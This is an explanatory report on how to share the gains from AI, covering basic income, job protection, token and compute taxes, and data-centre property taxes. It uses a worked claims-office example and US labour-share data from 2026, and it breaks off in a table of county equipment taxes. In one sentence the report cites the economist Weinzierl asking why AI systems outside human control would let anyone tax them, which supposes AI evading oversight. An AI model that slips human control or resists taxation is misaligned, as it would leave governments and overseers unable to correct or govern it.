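# Sharing the gains from AI: basic income, job protection and taxes on data centres

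## What there is to share, and how to judge a plan for sharing it

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that people used to be paid to do in offices, such as reading forms, answering letters and writing software. When a firm does the same work with fewer resources, economists call the extra output or saved cost a productivity gain. The gain can go to the firm's owners as profit, to its customers as lower prices, to the remaining workers as higher pay, or to the government as tax. The people whose work AI took over are not guaranteed a share.

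Much of the debate over how to share the gains from AI concerns three of the many proposals. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no test of income or work. Job protection means rules or payments that make it harder, slower or costlier to replace a worker. Special taxes on data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI runs, would raise money for the places that host them. These proposals are hard to compare because each involves a different sum of money, and a small example helps to distinguish the sums.

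### The claims office

An insurance claims office pays 100 workers $60,000 a year each, or $6 million in all. It buys an AI service that can handle half the claims, dismisses 50 workers and pays the AI's supplier $1 million a year. The wage bill falls by $3 million, the new bill adds $1 million, and the office comes out $2 million a year ahead. (The example leaves out benefits, severance, set-up costs and the employer's payroll tax.)

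Suppose also that the office sells its claims handling for $8 million a year and buys nothing from other firms except the AI, so its owners originally made a profit of $2 million. The table shows the result of giving the whole gain to one group at a time. The last column gives wages as a percentage of what the office produces (its sales minus the AI bill). This was 75% before the change.

| Who gets the $2 million | What happens | Wages as a share of the office's output |
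|---|---|---|
| Owners | Profit doubles to $4 million | 43% |
| Customers | Their total bill falls from $8 million to $6 million | 60% |
| The 50 who stay | Pay rises from $60,000 to $100,000 | 71% |
| Government, through a tax on profits | Revenue rises by $2 million | 43% |

Real cases combine the four, in proportions that vary over time. At first the owners keep nearly everything, because prices and wages have not changed yet. If rival offices buy the same AI, one will cut its price to win business and the others will have to follow, so the money moves to customers. If the remaining staff have a union, or skills that rivals want, some of it moves to them. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, describes a similar sequence in the 1990s, when a handful of technology firms took the first gains, cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wage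 growth followed. Roytburg adds that AI may not follow the same timetable.

The table leaves out the 50 dismissed workers. Even if they received the entire $2 million, each would get $40,000, which is $20,000 less than the old salary, because the other $1 million went to the AI's supplier. To match their old income, they would also have to earn something elsewhere. The country's gain also depends on whether they find other work. If all 50 find work of equal value, the country still has its claims handled and also gets whatever they now produce. If none of them finds work, the country handles as many claims as before, with 50 people idle and less computing power available for other purposes. The owners would be richer, but there would be no extra output to share.

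The labour share is the part of national income paid as wages and benefits, and the table's last column shows the equivalent for one office. When the remaining staff take the whole gain, the share still falls from 75% to 71%, because the $1 million that goes to the supplier now counts as the supplier's output rather than the office's. When the government takes the gain, the share stays at 43% even if the government gives the money to the dismissed workers, because statisticians measure the labour share before taxes and benefits. A country could therefore have a generous basic income and a low labour share, so the measure is useful as a warning sign but a poor way to judge a sharing policy.

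Governments take only part of the gain. The US federal tax on company profits is 21%, which comes to $420,000 on the office's $2 million. A single person earning $60,000 pays about $4,600 in payroll tax and about $5,000 in federal income tax, so the 50 dismissed workers used to pay about $480,000 in total. The treasury therefore loses about $60,000 a year, before paying any unemployment benefit. If the employer's matching payroll tax is included, the treasury loses about $710,000 and gains about $468,000. The true loss is smaller, since the supplier and the shareholders also pay some tax and many of the 50 will find jobs. Still, a loss is consistent with *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, in which Cheng and Schaal (2026) argue that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so a large shift of growth towards capital could cut revenue by a double-digit percentage. What to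 tax instead is a question for optimal-tax theory, the study of how to raise money with the least harm to the economy.

Whether a tax on the winners works depends partly on whether it falls on economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep an asset or a person in its present use. Suppose the supplier would have gone on providing its AI service for $400,000 a year, enough to cover its computing, staff and capital. The other $600,000 of the bill is rent. A tax on that rent can raise a good deal of money without driving the supplier out of business, but a tax that cuts into the $400,000 will eventually reduce the supply of the AI service or raise its price.

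Tax incidence means who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends the payment. Under a 20% tax on the AI bill, the supplier sends the government $200,000. If the office has nowhere else to buy, the supplier can raise its price to $1.2 million. The office's owners then bear the tax, unless they can pass it on to their customers by raising their own prices. If the office could easily switch to a rival that escapes the tax, the supplier has to hold its price and lose $200,000 of rent.

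### Where each policy takes hold

Job protection addresses the $3 million of lost wages. A rule that delays the dismissals by a year lets the workers keep all $3 million for that year. It costs the office the $2 million it would have gained, or the full $3 million if it has already signed for the AI. Softer measures allow the dismissals. A layoff tax charges the employer for each worker dismissed. Wage insurance temporarily pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If all 50 find work at $45,000 and the insurance covers half the loss, it costs $7,500 per worker, or $375,000 a year. All these measures help only people who had a job to lose, so someone who was about to apply to the claims office gets nothing.

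A data-centre tax usually applies to only a small part of the $1 million AI bill. If $300,000 of the bill pays for computing in a data centre, a 10% tax on that amount raises $30,000, or $600 for each dismissed worker. The money normally goes to the host community, the town, county or district where the data centre stands, rather than to those workers. That community may be a thousand miles from the office. If one data centre serves 500 such offices, the tax raises $15 million a year, or $750 per resident in a county of 20,000 people.

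The money for a basic income could come from income tax, a sales tax, company profits or AI itself, so it need not come from the claims office. Paying $1,000 a month to the 50 dismissed workers would cost $600,000 a year, well within the office's gain. Paying it to everyone in a town of 1,000 people would cost $12 million a year, six times the gain. Each dismissed worker would then receive $12,000 a year, a fifth of the old salary. But the payment would reach people the other policies miss, including the applicant the office never hired. It would also reach the office's owners, though the taxes that fund it could take their payment back.

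### Jobs, pay and the labour share at the end of 2026

The best official series on the division of income is American. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share at 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7% after inflation. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose 18.7%. The second-quarter release showed output per hour up 2.2% over the year and hourly pay and benefits down 0.1% after inflation. At the level of the whole economy, this pattern resembles the first row of the claims-office table.

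Some of the gap between productivity and pay comes from the choice of price index. The Bureau adjusts pay by consumer prices, which an oil shock pushed up in the spring and summer, and adjusts output by the prices of what businesses sell. But the profit figures, which don't depend on that choice, also suggest a gap.

A broader measure from the Commerce Department has drawn more headlines. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Commerce Department's figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay, whereas the Bureau's covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. Either measure can be used to follow the trend, but it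 is a mistake to compare a figure from one with a figure from the other. In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, one percentage point is worth about $310 billion a year.

The long-run data suggest that AI has not contributed much so far to the fall in US workers' share of national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for the start of 2000. So between seven and ten points of the eleven-point fall since 2000 had happened by the 2010s, before offices could buy AI chatbots. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the current divergence largely predate the AI boom, and that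 labour's share could fall below 50%.

Productivity growth is still within its historical range. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and about level with the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was much stronger, at an annualised 4.9%, but the Bureau first estimated it at 3.6%, and a revision that large is a reason not to read much into one quarter.

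The jobs figures are odd but not alarming. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), but unemployment fell to 4.0%. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. The labour economist Guy Berger disagrees in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), arguing that the labour force is probably not shrinking yet, that 80.7% of people of prime working age have jobs, and that one weak month is noise. Pay looks weaker than employment, as hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. AI is also creating some work while construction lasts, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November.

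The same calm could also mean that firms are adjusting by not hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. The claims office could also shrink by not hiring. If 15% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it goes from 100 workers to 50 in a little over four years without dismissing anyone. The change would not appear in layoff statistics, and a layoff tax would raise no money from it.

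If AI affects jobs through hiring, young people should feel it first, but studies disagree on whether they have. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (August 2025, revised August 2026), used payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 to compare unemployment among recent graduates with that among graduates of earlier summers, older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant rise relative to any of these groups. Including graduates who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to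 the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

The two results can both be true. A graduate who fails to get a junior programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in programming but does not change the unemployment rate. That graduate would lose pay and prospects more than work, and wage insurance would not help someone who never held the better job. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment across the economy as a whole.

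Much of the public debate relies on a different number, the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted these since 2023 from companies' announcements. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 75,321 announced cuts for all reasons in November 2026, up 71% on October, but only 692,510 for the year to date, down 41% on 2025. Employers cited AI for 28% of the November total. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers are now among the employers citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the sector's highest month on record, just above November 2008.

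The series is a weak measure of what AI has done to jobs, though. The monthly figures vary widely, from 142 cuts that employers attributed to AI in December 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), to 20,992 in November 2026, more than 16 times the October figure. The November figure and a total of 142,393 for the first eleven months of 2026 come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Challenger's figures. The total averages about 13,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. The count also records plans, some of which stretch over years; Procter & Gamble's, announced in November, runs to 2030. Employers choose which reason to give, and reorganising around AI sounds better to shareholders than falling sales. The count misses firms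 that simply stop hiring. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast want layoff plans to name the work that AI changes. A policy that depends on proving that AI caused a dismissal would need at least that information.

None of this is a forecast. Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, review earlier waves of automation and conclude that these affected the distribution of gains much more than total employment. Computers reduced the number of clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale, while work grew at the top and bottom. The paper also describes the "China shock", in which US districts that competed with Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 lost jobs and wages and had still not recovered in 2019,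 partly because few people moved away. Some towns can therefore be in serious trouble even when the country as a whole is at full employment.

Cheng and Schaal's survey of forecasts shows how uncertain the gains from AI are. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add about 1% to output over ten years, while other estimates put the increase in productivity growth at 1 to 2.5 percentage points every year. In a $31 trillion economy, Acemoglu's forecast implies about $310 billion a year by the end of the decade, and the others imply between $3 trillion and almost $9 trillion. The forecasts date from 2023 and 2024, when AI models could do far less, so the low end now looks less likely. Job losses may also come suddenly. Cheng and Schaal cite research finding that up to 90% of automation-related losses come in the first year of a recession, and the United States has not had a recession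 since firms began to buy AI systems.

### Six tests for a plan

Because the size and timing of the gain are so unclear, a plan has to be judged on how it would work whether the losses are small or large. Six questions cover most of that judgement.

1. Who does it reach? The claims office alone produces several groups: the 50 dismissed, the 50 who stay, the applicants it never hires, and the residents near the data centre that now does the work. Most plans reach one or two of these.

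2. How much money moves, per person and in total? The yardstick is the $60,000 that each dismissed worker lost. Replacing half of it for all 50 takes $1.5 million a year, or three-quarters of the office's gain.

3. How fast does the money arrive? Rent falls due within weeks of the last pay cheque, and a new tax can take years to pass and collect. Some plans wait for unemployment to reach a set level before they pay anything, which saves money and risks being late.

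4. Who pays, once prices and wages have adjusted? This is the question of incidence, and the name on the tax form doesn't settle it.

5. What does the plan do to the decision to automate? The office gains $2 million a year, or $40,000 for each worker it replaces. A yearly charge below that makes the change less profitable without stopping it. A charge above it stops the change, and then there is no gain to share and no revenue from the charge either.

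6. Does it last? If the price of the AI service falls from $1 million to $100,000, a tax on the bill shrinks by nine-tenths while the workers' lost pay is still $3 million. Politics can wear a plan down too. Cheng and Schaal make this point about a basic income, which needs a willing government every year, and prefer to give people a stake in the capital itself, since property is harder to take back.

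## Deciding what to tax

To pay for a basic income or for help to dismissed workers, a government has to choose what to tax (the tax base). It could tax wages, household spending, profits, capital in general, the computing that AI runs on, the tokens (short pieces of text or other data) that AI models process, or data centres. Some of these tax bases are much larger than others, and some can move abroad.

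The claims office's 50 dismissed workers used to pay about $480,000 a year in payroll and income tax. The table lists what the government could tax once the AI is running, and roughly how much extra tax it would need to charge on each base, as a rate, to recover that revenue if nobody changed their behaviour.

| Base | Size with AI in place | Extra rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 50 who stay | $3 million | 16% |
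| Customers' spending | $8 million | 6% |
| The office's profit | $4 million | 12% |
| The AI supplier's rent | $600,000 | 80% |
| The AI bill (a token tax) | $1 million | 48% |
| Computing (a compute tax) | $300,000 | 160% |
| The data centre's land, buildings and power | Part of the $300,000 | Over 160% |

The profit row assumes that the owners keep the gain. If competition passes it to customers, profit returns to $2 million, spending falls to $6 million, and the rates become 24% on profit and 8% on spending, so spending is the steadier base. A general tax on capital applies the profit row to the whole economy and adds interest, dividends and capital gains. Taxes on AI alone could not fill the gap at the percentage rates now under discussion. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes proposals with rates from 2% to 10%.

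### Why wages may not be enough

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Payroll taxes bring in 36% of the total and individual income tax 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If AI reduces the pay of a large part of the workforce, the government loses revenue just as more people need its help.

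The two economists' technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, includes a formula for the most that a flat tax on wages can raise. Let s be the labour share, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their work when tax takes more of their pay. The maximum revenue, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5 and a labour share of 60%, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of output. With a labour share of 29%, the maximum is 25%, roughly what all levels of US government now collect in taxes, and reaching it would take a wage tax of 87%. With a labour share of 10%, the maximum is under 10%. If AI makes the economy several times larger, though, wage taxes could raise more dollars than they do today but a smaller share of output.

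Korinek and Lockwood's advice on what to tax instead has been influential and suits AI companies in some respects, so Korinek's ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are relevant. Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when the work came out. The Brookings Institution, the think tank that published the shorter article, says Anthropic had no input and no right to review it. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that Korinek has since taken leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic's economic research team. The central argument is much older than Anthropic, and readers can check it for themselves.

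### The case for taxing spending first

The argument starts with production efficiency, a result Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. A government that wants revenue should avoid taxing the things firms use to make other things, because this changes how they produce. Suppose a worker handles the office's hardest claims for $60,000 a year and an AI service could do the same for $58,000. A 10% tax on the service raises its price to $63,800, so the office keeps the worker. The country spends $60,000 of resources on a job that needed only $58,000, and the tax raises nothing.

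Second, a tax on investment returns takes more the longer people save. Someone who invests $1,000 at 5% has about $4,320 after 30 years, but about $2,430 if the government taxes the yearly return at 40%. The tax therefore discourages the investment that would have paid for more machines. The normal return is the return just high enough to induce an investment. Korinek and Lockwood would leave it untaxed for now and tax only the economic rent above it.

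A tax on consumption avoids both problems. It cuts what people can buy today and in 30 years by the same proportion, and if firms can reclaim it on their purchases, it doesn't affect their choice of inputs. It also falls on existing wealth, since owners pay when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at a rate of t/(1 + t). They estimate that raising everything US governments now collect would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%, which by their formula is equivalent to 27% on wages and existing wealth.

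A sales tax alone takes a larger share of income from poor households, because they spend most of what they earn. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government pays the revenue out equally. With a 25% tax and a payment of $5,000 per person, someone who spends $20,000 before tax breaks even, and someone who spends $200,000 pays a net $45,000.

Under these principles, a government could put a token tax on a household's chatbot subscription but would exempt the claims office's $1 million AI bill. Without the exemption, a software company would pay the tax on the tokens it used to build a claims tool, and the office would pay it again when it bought the tool. Korinek and Lockwood treat chips and robots as productive capital, and compare a compute tax now to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

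Korinek and Lockwood change their advice for a later stage, in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of what they earn. Little of that income would become wages or household spending, so a government would have to tax the systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now slows its growth. In their simplest model the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people put on next year's consumption relative to this year's. At the usual estimate of 0.96, the government takes 4% of the whole capital stock each year, not 4% of the income from it. If the stock would otherwise grow by 20% a year, that is about a quarter of the growth. Another standard assumption about people's preferences raises the rate to 11%.

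### Replies, and the case for taxing rents now

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, who commented on an earlier draft, doubts that taxing capital is such a radical step. Weinzierl's main point in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) is that most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. Weinzierl argues that they do so because taxes also help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the lost investment, especially if AI makes a few owners very rich. Weinzierl also asks why, in the later stage, AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax them.

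Korinek and Lockwood's theory also gives some support to taxing capital sooner, as a supplement to a consumption tax, when a government can't raise that tax far enough and wealth is very unequal. The United States has state sales taxes but no national one. If Congress will never pass one, capital taxes deserve more weight than they get in Korinek and Lockwood's main recommendation.

The production-efficiency example also assumes that the worker could have produced $60,000 of value elsewhere, which is why it counts $2,000 as wasted. If the worker would otherwise have had no job, keeping the worker saves the country $58,000 of computing without reducing other output. Korinek and Lockwood's model has no involuntary unemployment, so a tax on AI could do less harm in a slump than their result implies. They accept one reason besides revenue to tax AI inputs, which comes from Korinek's work with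 Joseph Stiglitz. Such a tax can push inventors towards tools that make workers more productive, though this stops working once human labour is worth very little.

Supporters of an AI tax want its revenue to rise with unemployment. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat whose bill would tax AI companies, argues in an interview on TaxProf Blog that AI use would rise along with unemployment, while company profits might be unrelated to AI. Bill Gates argues that the tax system already encourages firms to replace people with machines. That is a reason to tax labour and capital more equally, which governments can do without defining AI. Several specialists quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* prefer a broad approach of this kind. Patel and Gordon at Brookings want heavier taxes on capital in general, while the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to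 tax capital gains that now go untaxed. The Tax Foundation opposes singling out data centres and would tax the resulting profits instead.

Almost everyone in this debate can support a tax on rents, at least in principle, and under Korinek and Lockwood's theory it need not wait until AI replaces most workers. They say explicitly that if the companies that make AI chips earn monopoly profits, taxing those profits is efficient. A 50% tax on the rent that the claims office's supplier earns would raise $300,000.

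Rent is hard to identify. One way to isolate it is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on its loans. At a 25% rate, the government in effect pays a quarter of the cost and takes a quarter of the proceeds, so an investment that would just break even without the tax still does so with it. Only returns above that level produce revenue. For this to work, the government must also refund a quarter of any losses, which treasuries dislike.

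Risk also makes rent harder to measure. If five companies each spend $1 billion on a new model and only one succeeds, the winner needs to earn back $5 billion for the group to break even. Its $4 billion surplus looks like rent afterwards, but nobody would have invested without the prospect of it. A one-off levy on companies that have already succeeded has the same problem. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a single 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. An unexpected levy cannot discourage past investment, but future investors will wonder whether there will be another.

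### Why a token tax might fade

Three economists who care more about inequality than efficiency reach a different ranking. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe production with two ingredients. Physical capital, K, covers buildings, machines, chips and robots. Cognitive input, S, is the thinking that directs them, which can come from people, H, or from AI software. Output, Y, is

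Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The constants α and β set the weight of each input. When θ is below zero, capital and thinking are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. The exponent ω similarly determines whether people and AI are complements. AI is a tool that needs a person when ω is below zero, but can do every essential task alone when ω is between zero and one. Physical capital's share of income is α(K/Y)^θ. Because θ is negative, this share rises as each unit of capital produces more output.

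In a numerical example, α is one half, θ is −1, capital and human work are each fixed at one unit, and one unit of AI does the same thinking as one unit of human work.

| Units of AI | Output | Physical capital's share | People's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.80 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

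Thinking becomes so plentiful that an extra unit adds almost nothing, and chips and robots become the bottleneck, so their owners collect the income. Between the second row and the last, revenue from a 10% tax on AI software would fall from 1.7% of output to 0.1%, while revenue from a 10% tax on capital income would rise from 6.7% to 9.9%. Growiec and colleagues let capital grow over time, but they expect it to be the slowest-growing essential input, so the direction is the same.

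They find that the software share also shrinks if AI never learns to do every task, because people then remain a bottleneck and keep a sizeable share of income. The base for a token tax therefore shrinks too, but wages can still be taxed. The token tax does best early on, when it may reduce inequality more than a capital tax because so few people own AI companies. Either tax reduces inequality only if the revenue is distributed as equal payments.

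The result depends mainly on θ being below zero. If θ were +0.5, plentiful thinking could substitute for scarce machines, and in the row with eight units of AI, physical capital would receive 25% of income and AI software 67%. The token tax would then be the lasting one. A negative θ is plausible, since software can't run without chips or move goods without machines, but nobody has observed an economy in which AI does most of the thinking.

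Growiec and colleagues also assume that each ingredient's income roughly matches its contribution to output, which rules out a large and lasting monopoly profit on AI software. Prices so far give this assumption some support. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The average price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, partly because of price cuts and partly because customers chose cheaper models. But Anthropic still charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI, and Ramp's economist thinks it probably has some pricing power, though less than before.

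Real token taxes would also fade more slowly than the model implies, because the price of a token includes the cost of the chips that produced it. Of the claims office's $1 million AI bill, $300,000 pays for computing. If competition wiped out the supplier's rent, a percentage tax on the bill would become close to a compute tax. Growiec and colleagues also don't work out how much investment a capital tax would deter, so their ranking doesn't address Korinek and Lockwood's objection to that tax.

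### A fixed rate on a falling price

A per-token tax can be a fixed amount or a percentage of the price. The choice matters more for tokens than for most goods because token prices have fallen quickly. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. At the full 50 cents, the tax would have equalled 43% of the average price in March and 74% in September. It would have more than doubled the cost of OpenAI's tokens, which averaged 48 cents per million by September, and added 56% to the cost of Anthropic's, which averaged 90 cents. A fixed tax is a higher percentage of the price for cheaper models, and Congress would have to keep cutting it as prices fell to stop it from becoming prohibitive.

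A percentage tax adjusts by itself when prices change, but its revenue falls when prices fall unless use grows fast enough. If the price drops by 90% and firms use five times as many tokens, revenue halves. Under a fixed tax per token, a provider could cut its tax bill by counting the same document as fewer, longer tokens, because companies decide how their software divides text.

Casar's bill deals with some of this by taxing either 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. The 2% rate would apply only where the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for example when a company gives them away inside another product. These are the rates when unemployment is 5% or less, and both rise as unemployment goes above that. On what the claims office pays for AI, the tax would be $30,000 a year, a sixteenth of the lost tax on wages.

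Models that a company can download and run on its own servers create another gap. Cuban would exempt open-source models. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, his bill would charge a company that deploys such a model only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax inspectors would have to establish why a firm has fewer staff, which is hard to do, judging by the layoff figures. For now the gap is small, since only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

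### Capital that can leave

A compute tax depends on where the chips are. If one country charges 10% on the $300,000 of computing behind the office's AI, the supplier can save $30,000 by serving the office from a data centre abroad, and the claims would reach it just as quickly. Companies can't move existing data centres, but they can build new ones elsewhere. The Tax Foundation raised this objection to two Senate proposals that would tax American data centres more heavily but not foreign ones. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same point about blocking data centres, but he expects companies to keep building them in the United States without subsidies because demand is so strong. That suggests the country could tax data centres somewhat without driving the investment abroad.

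A company can shift its profits abroad without moving any buildings. Suppose the supplier sells to the office through a local subsidiary, which receives $1 million, spends $400,000 on running the service and pays $600,000 to its foreign parent for the right to use the model. The subsidiary has no taxable profit, so a local profits tax raises nothing at any rate, while a 10% tax on the subsidiary's sales raises $100,000.

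Land and household spending are harder to move. A land tax also can't reduce the amount of land. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so a land tax can't fund a large programme yet. They think taxing capital in general requires international coordination in many cases, and expect tax havens to benefit without it.

### Countries that host AI firms and countries that buy from them

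*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares the two kinds of country using a computer model of households, firms, a government and foreign owners. When the owners of the AI live in the country, as in the United States, the profit stays there and the problem is inequality at home. The government can tax the owners' wealth, dividends and capital gains because they are residents. Such a country also has the most to lose if a tax drives AI companies abroad.

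A country that buys its AI from abroad, such as Britain, has few of those owners to tax. In Wossnig's model, such a country pays about 13% of its output every year in licence fees to the foreign AI company, which uses much of the money to buy up the country's capital. The table gives the country's long-run results.

| Policy in the buying country | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
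|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% tax on AI companies' sales | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The tax on sales raises the same 3.7% even if four-fifths of the servers move abroad, because it depends on where the customers are. The objection that AI taxes drive computing overseas is therefore much weaker for Britain than for the United States.

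The 13% is not a forecast, because it depends on an assumed size for the rent. Wossnig sets the AI owner's markup at a quarter of the value that thinking work adds, and finds the same ranking of policies for markups between a tenth and two-fifths. If Growiec and colleagues are right that AI software's share of income will shrink as the software becomes plentiful, there will be much less to tax. The ownership figures assume that the foreign company reinvests all its fees in the buying country. If it spent them all on that country's goods instead, it would end up owning none of the country's capital. If the AI company can offer less to a country that taxes it, output in the model settles at about 78% of its untaxed level. Tax treaties also limit how much a country can tax licence fees, and taxes on digital sales have already angered the US government.

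A country that buys AI from a foreign company also faces a conflict between production efficiency and getting a share of that company's rent. A tax on household spending falls mostly on the country's own residents, so to reach the rent it has to tax the AI that its businesses buy as an input. This benefits the country only if the AI company, rather than its local customers, bears most of the tax.

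A county with a data centre is in a similar position to the buying country, since the profits go to owners who usually live elsewhere. But the county has fewer taxes to choose from, because it can't tax licence fees or the AI company's sales around the world. It can mostly tax the land, the building and the machines inside, and perhaps the electricity they use.

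## Designing a tax on data centres

A data centre is easier to tax than the AI that runs inside it. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), asks how a tax official would identify one robot or one token. Officials already know how to value a building, and a meter records how much electricity it uses.

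*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centres. Seven are charges on the site: a sales tax on what it buys, a property tax, an electricity tax, an emissions tax, a water fee, a flat facility fee and a tax on gross receipts. The other three are the loss of federal tax breaks, a tax on cloud computing, and payments into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access. The catalogue lists an eleventh, on computer equipment, under chip taxes. Some local governments would need their state's permission to impose these taxes.

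### A 100-megawatt site

A data centre that can draw 100 megawatts and runs at 80% of that on average uses 700,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year. In this example, the land, buildings, power supply and cooling cost $1 billion and last 20 years, and the servers and network equipment cost $2 billion. *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025) gives the usual life of cloud-computing equipment as five to six years, but often three for AI, so the operator here replaces a third of its servers and network equipment every year.

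With electricity at $80 per MWh, the site costs about $770 million a year to run: $667 million for servers, $56 million for power and $50 million for the buildings. Suppose it sells its computing for $1 billion a year. These round figures leave out staff and interest, and real sites differ from them a good deal. The tax yields below scale with the figures used.

### Land, buildings and computers

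Counties and cities tax land and buildings. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, charges $0.805 a year per $100 of value, or about $8 million on this site. The tax base is stable because the building stays in place for decades. Owners reduce the tax mainly by appealing against the valuation or negotiating a discount before they build.

The computers bring in far more, because they cost more and Loudoun taxes them at $4.15 per $100. The county values equipment at a percentage of its original cost that falls each year, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The tax consultancy DMA gives the percentages for 2026 as 60, 45, 30, 15, 10 and then 5. *Business Tangible Property Tax*, from neighbouring Prince William County, gives a steeper schedule of 50, 35, 20, 10 and then 5. Henrico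 County, near Richmond, uses 50, 30, 20 and then 10, according to its development agency, Henrico EDA. The table applies all three schedules to $2 billion of servers.

| Tax year after purchase | Loudoun, $4.15 per $100 | Prince William, $4.50 | Henrico, $2.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49.8m | $45.0m | $26.0m |
| 2 | $37.4m | $31.5m | $15.6m |
| 3 | $24.9m | $18.0m | $10.4m |
| 4 | $12.5m | $9.0m | $5.2m |
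| 5 | $8.3m | $4.5m | $5.2m |
| 6 | $4.2m | $4.5m | $5.2m |
| Yearly yield if the operator replaces a third each year | $37.4m | $31.5m | $17.3m |

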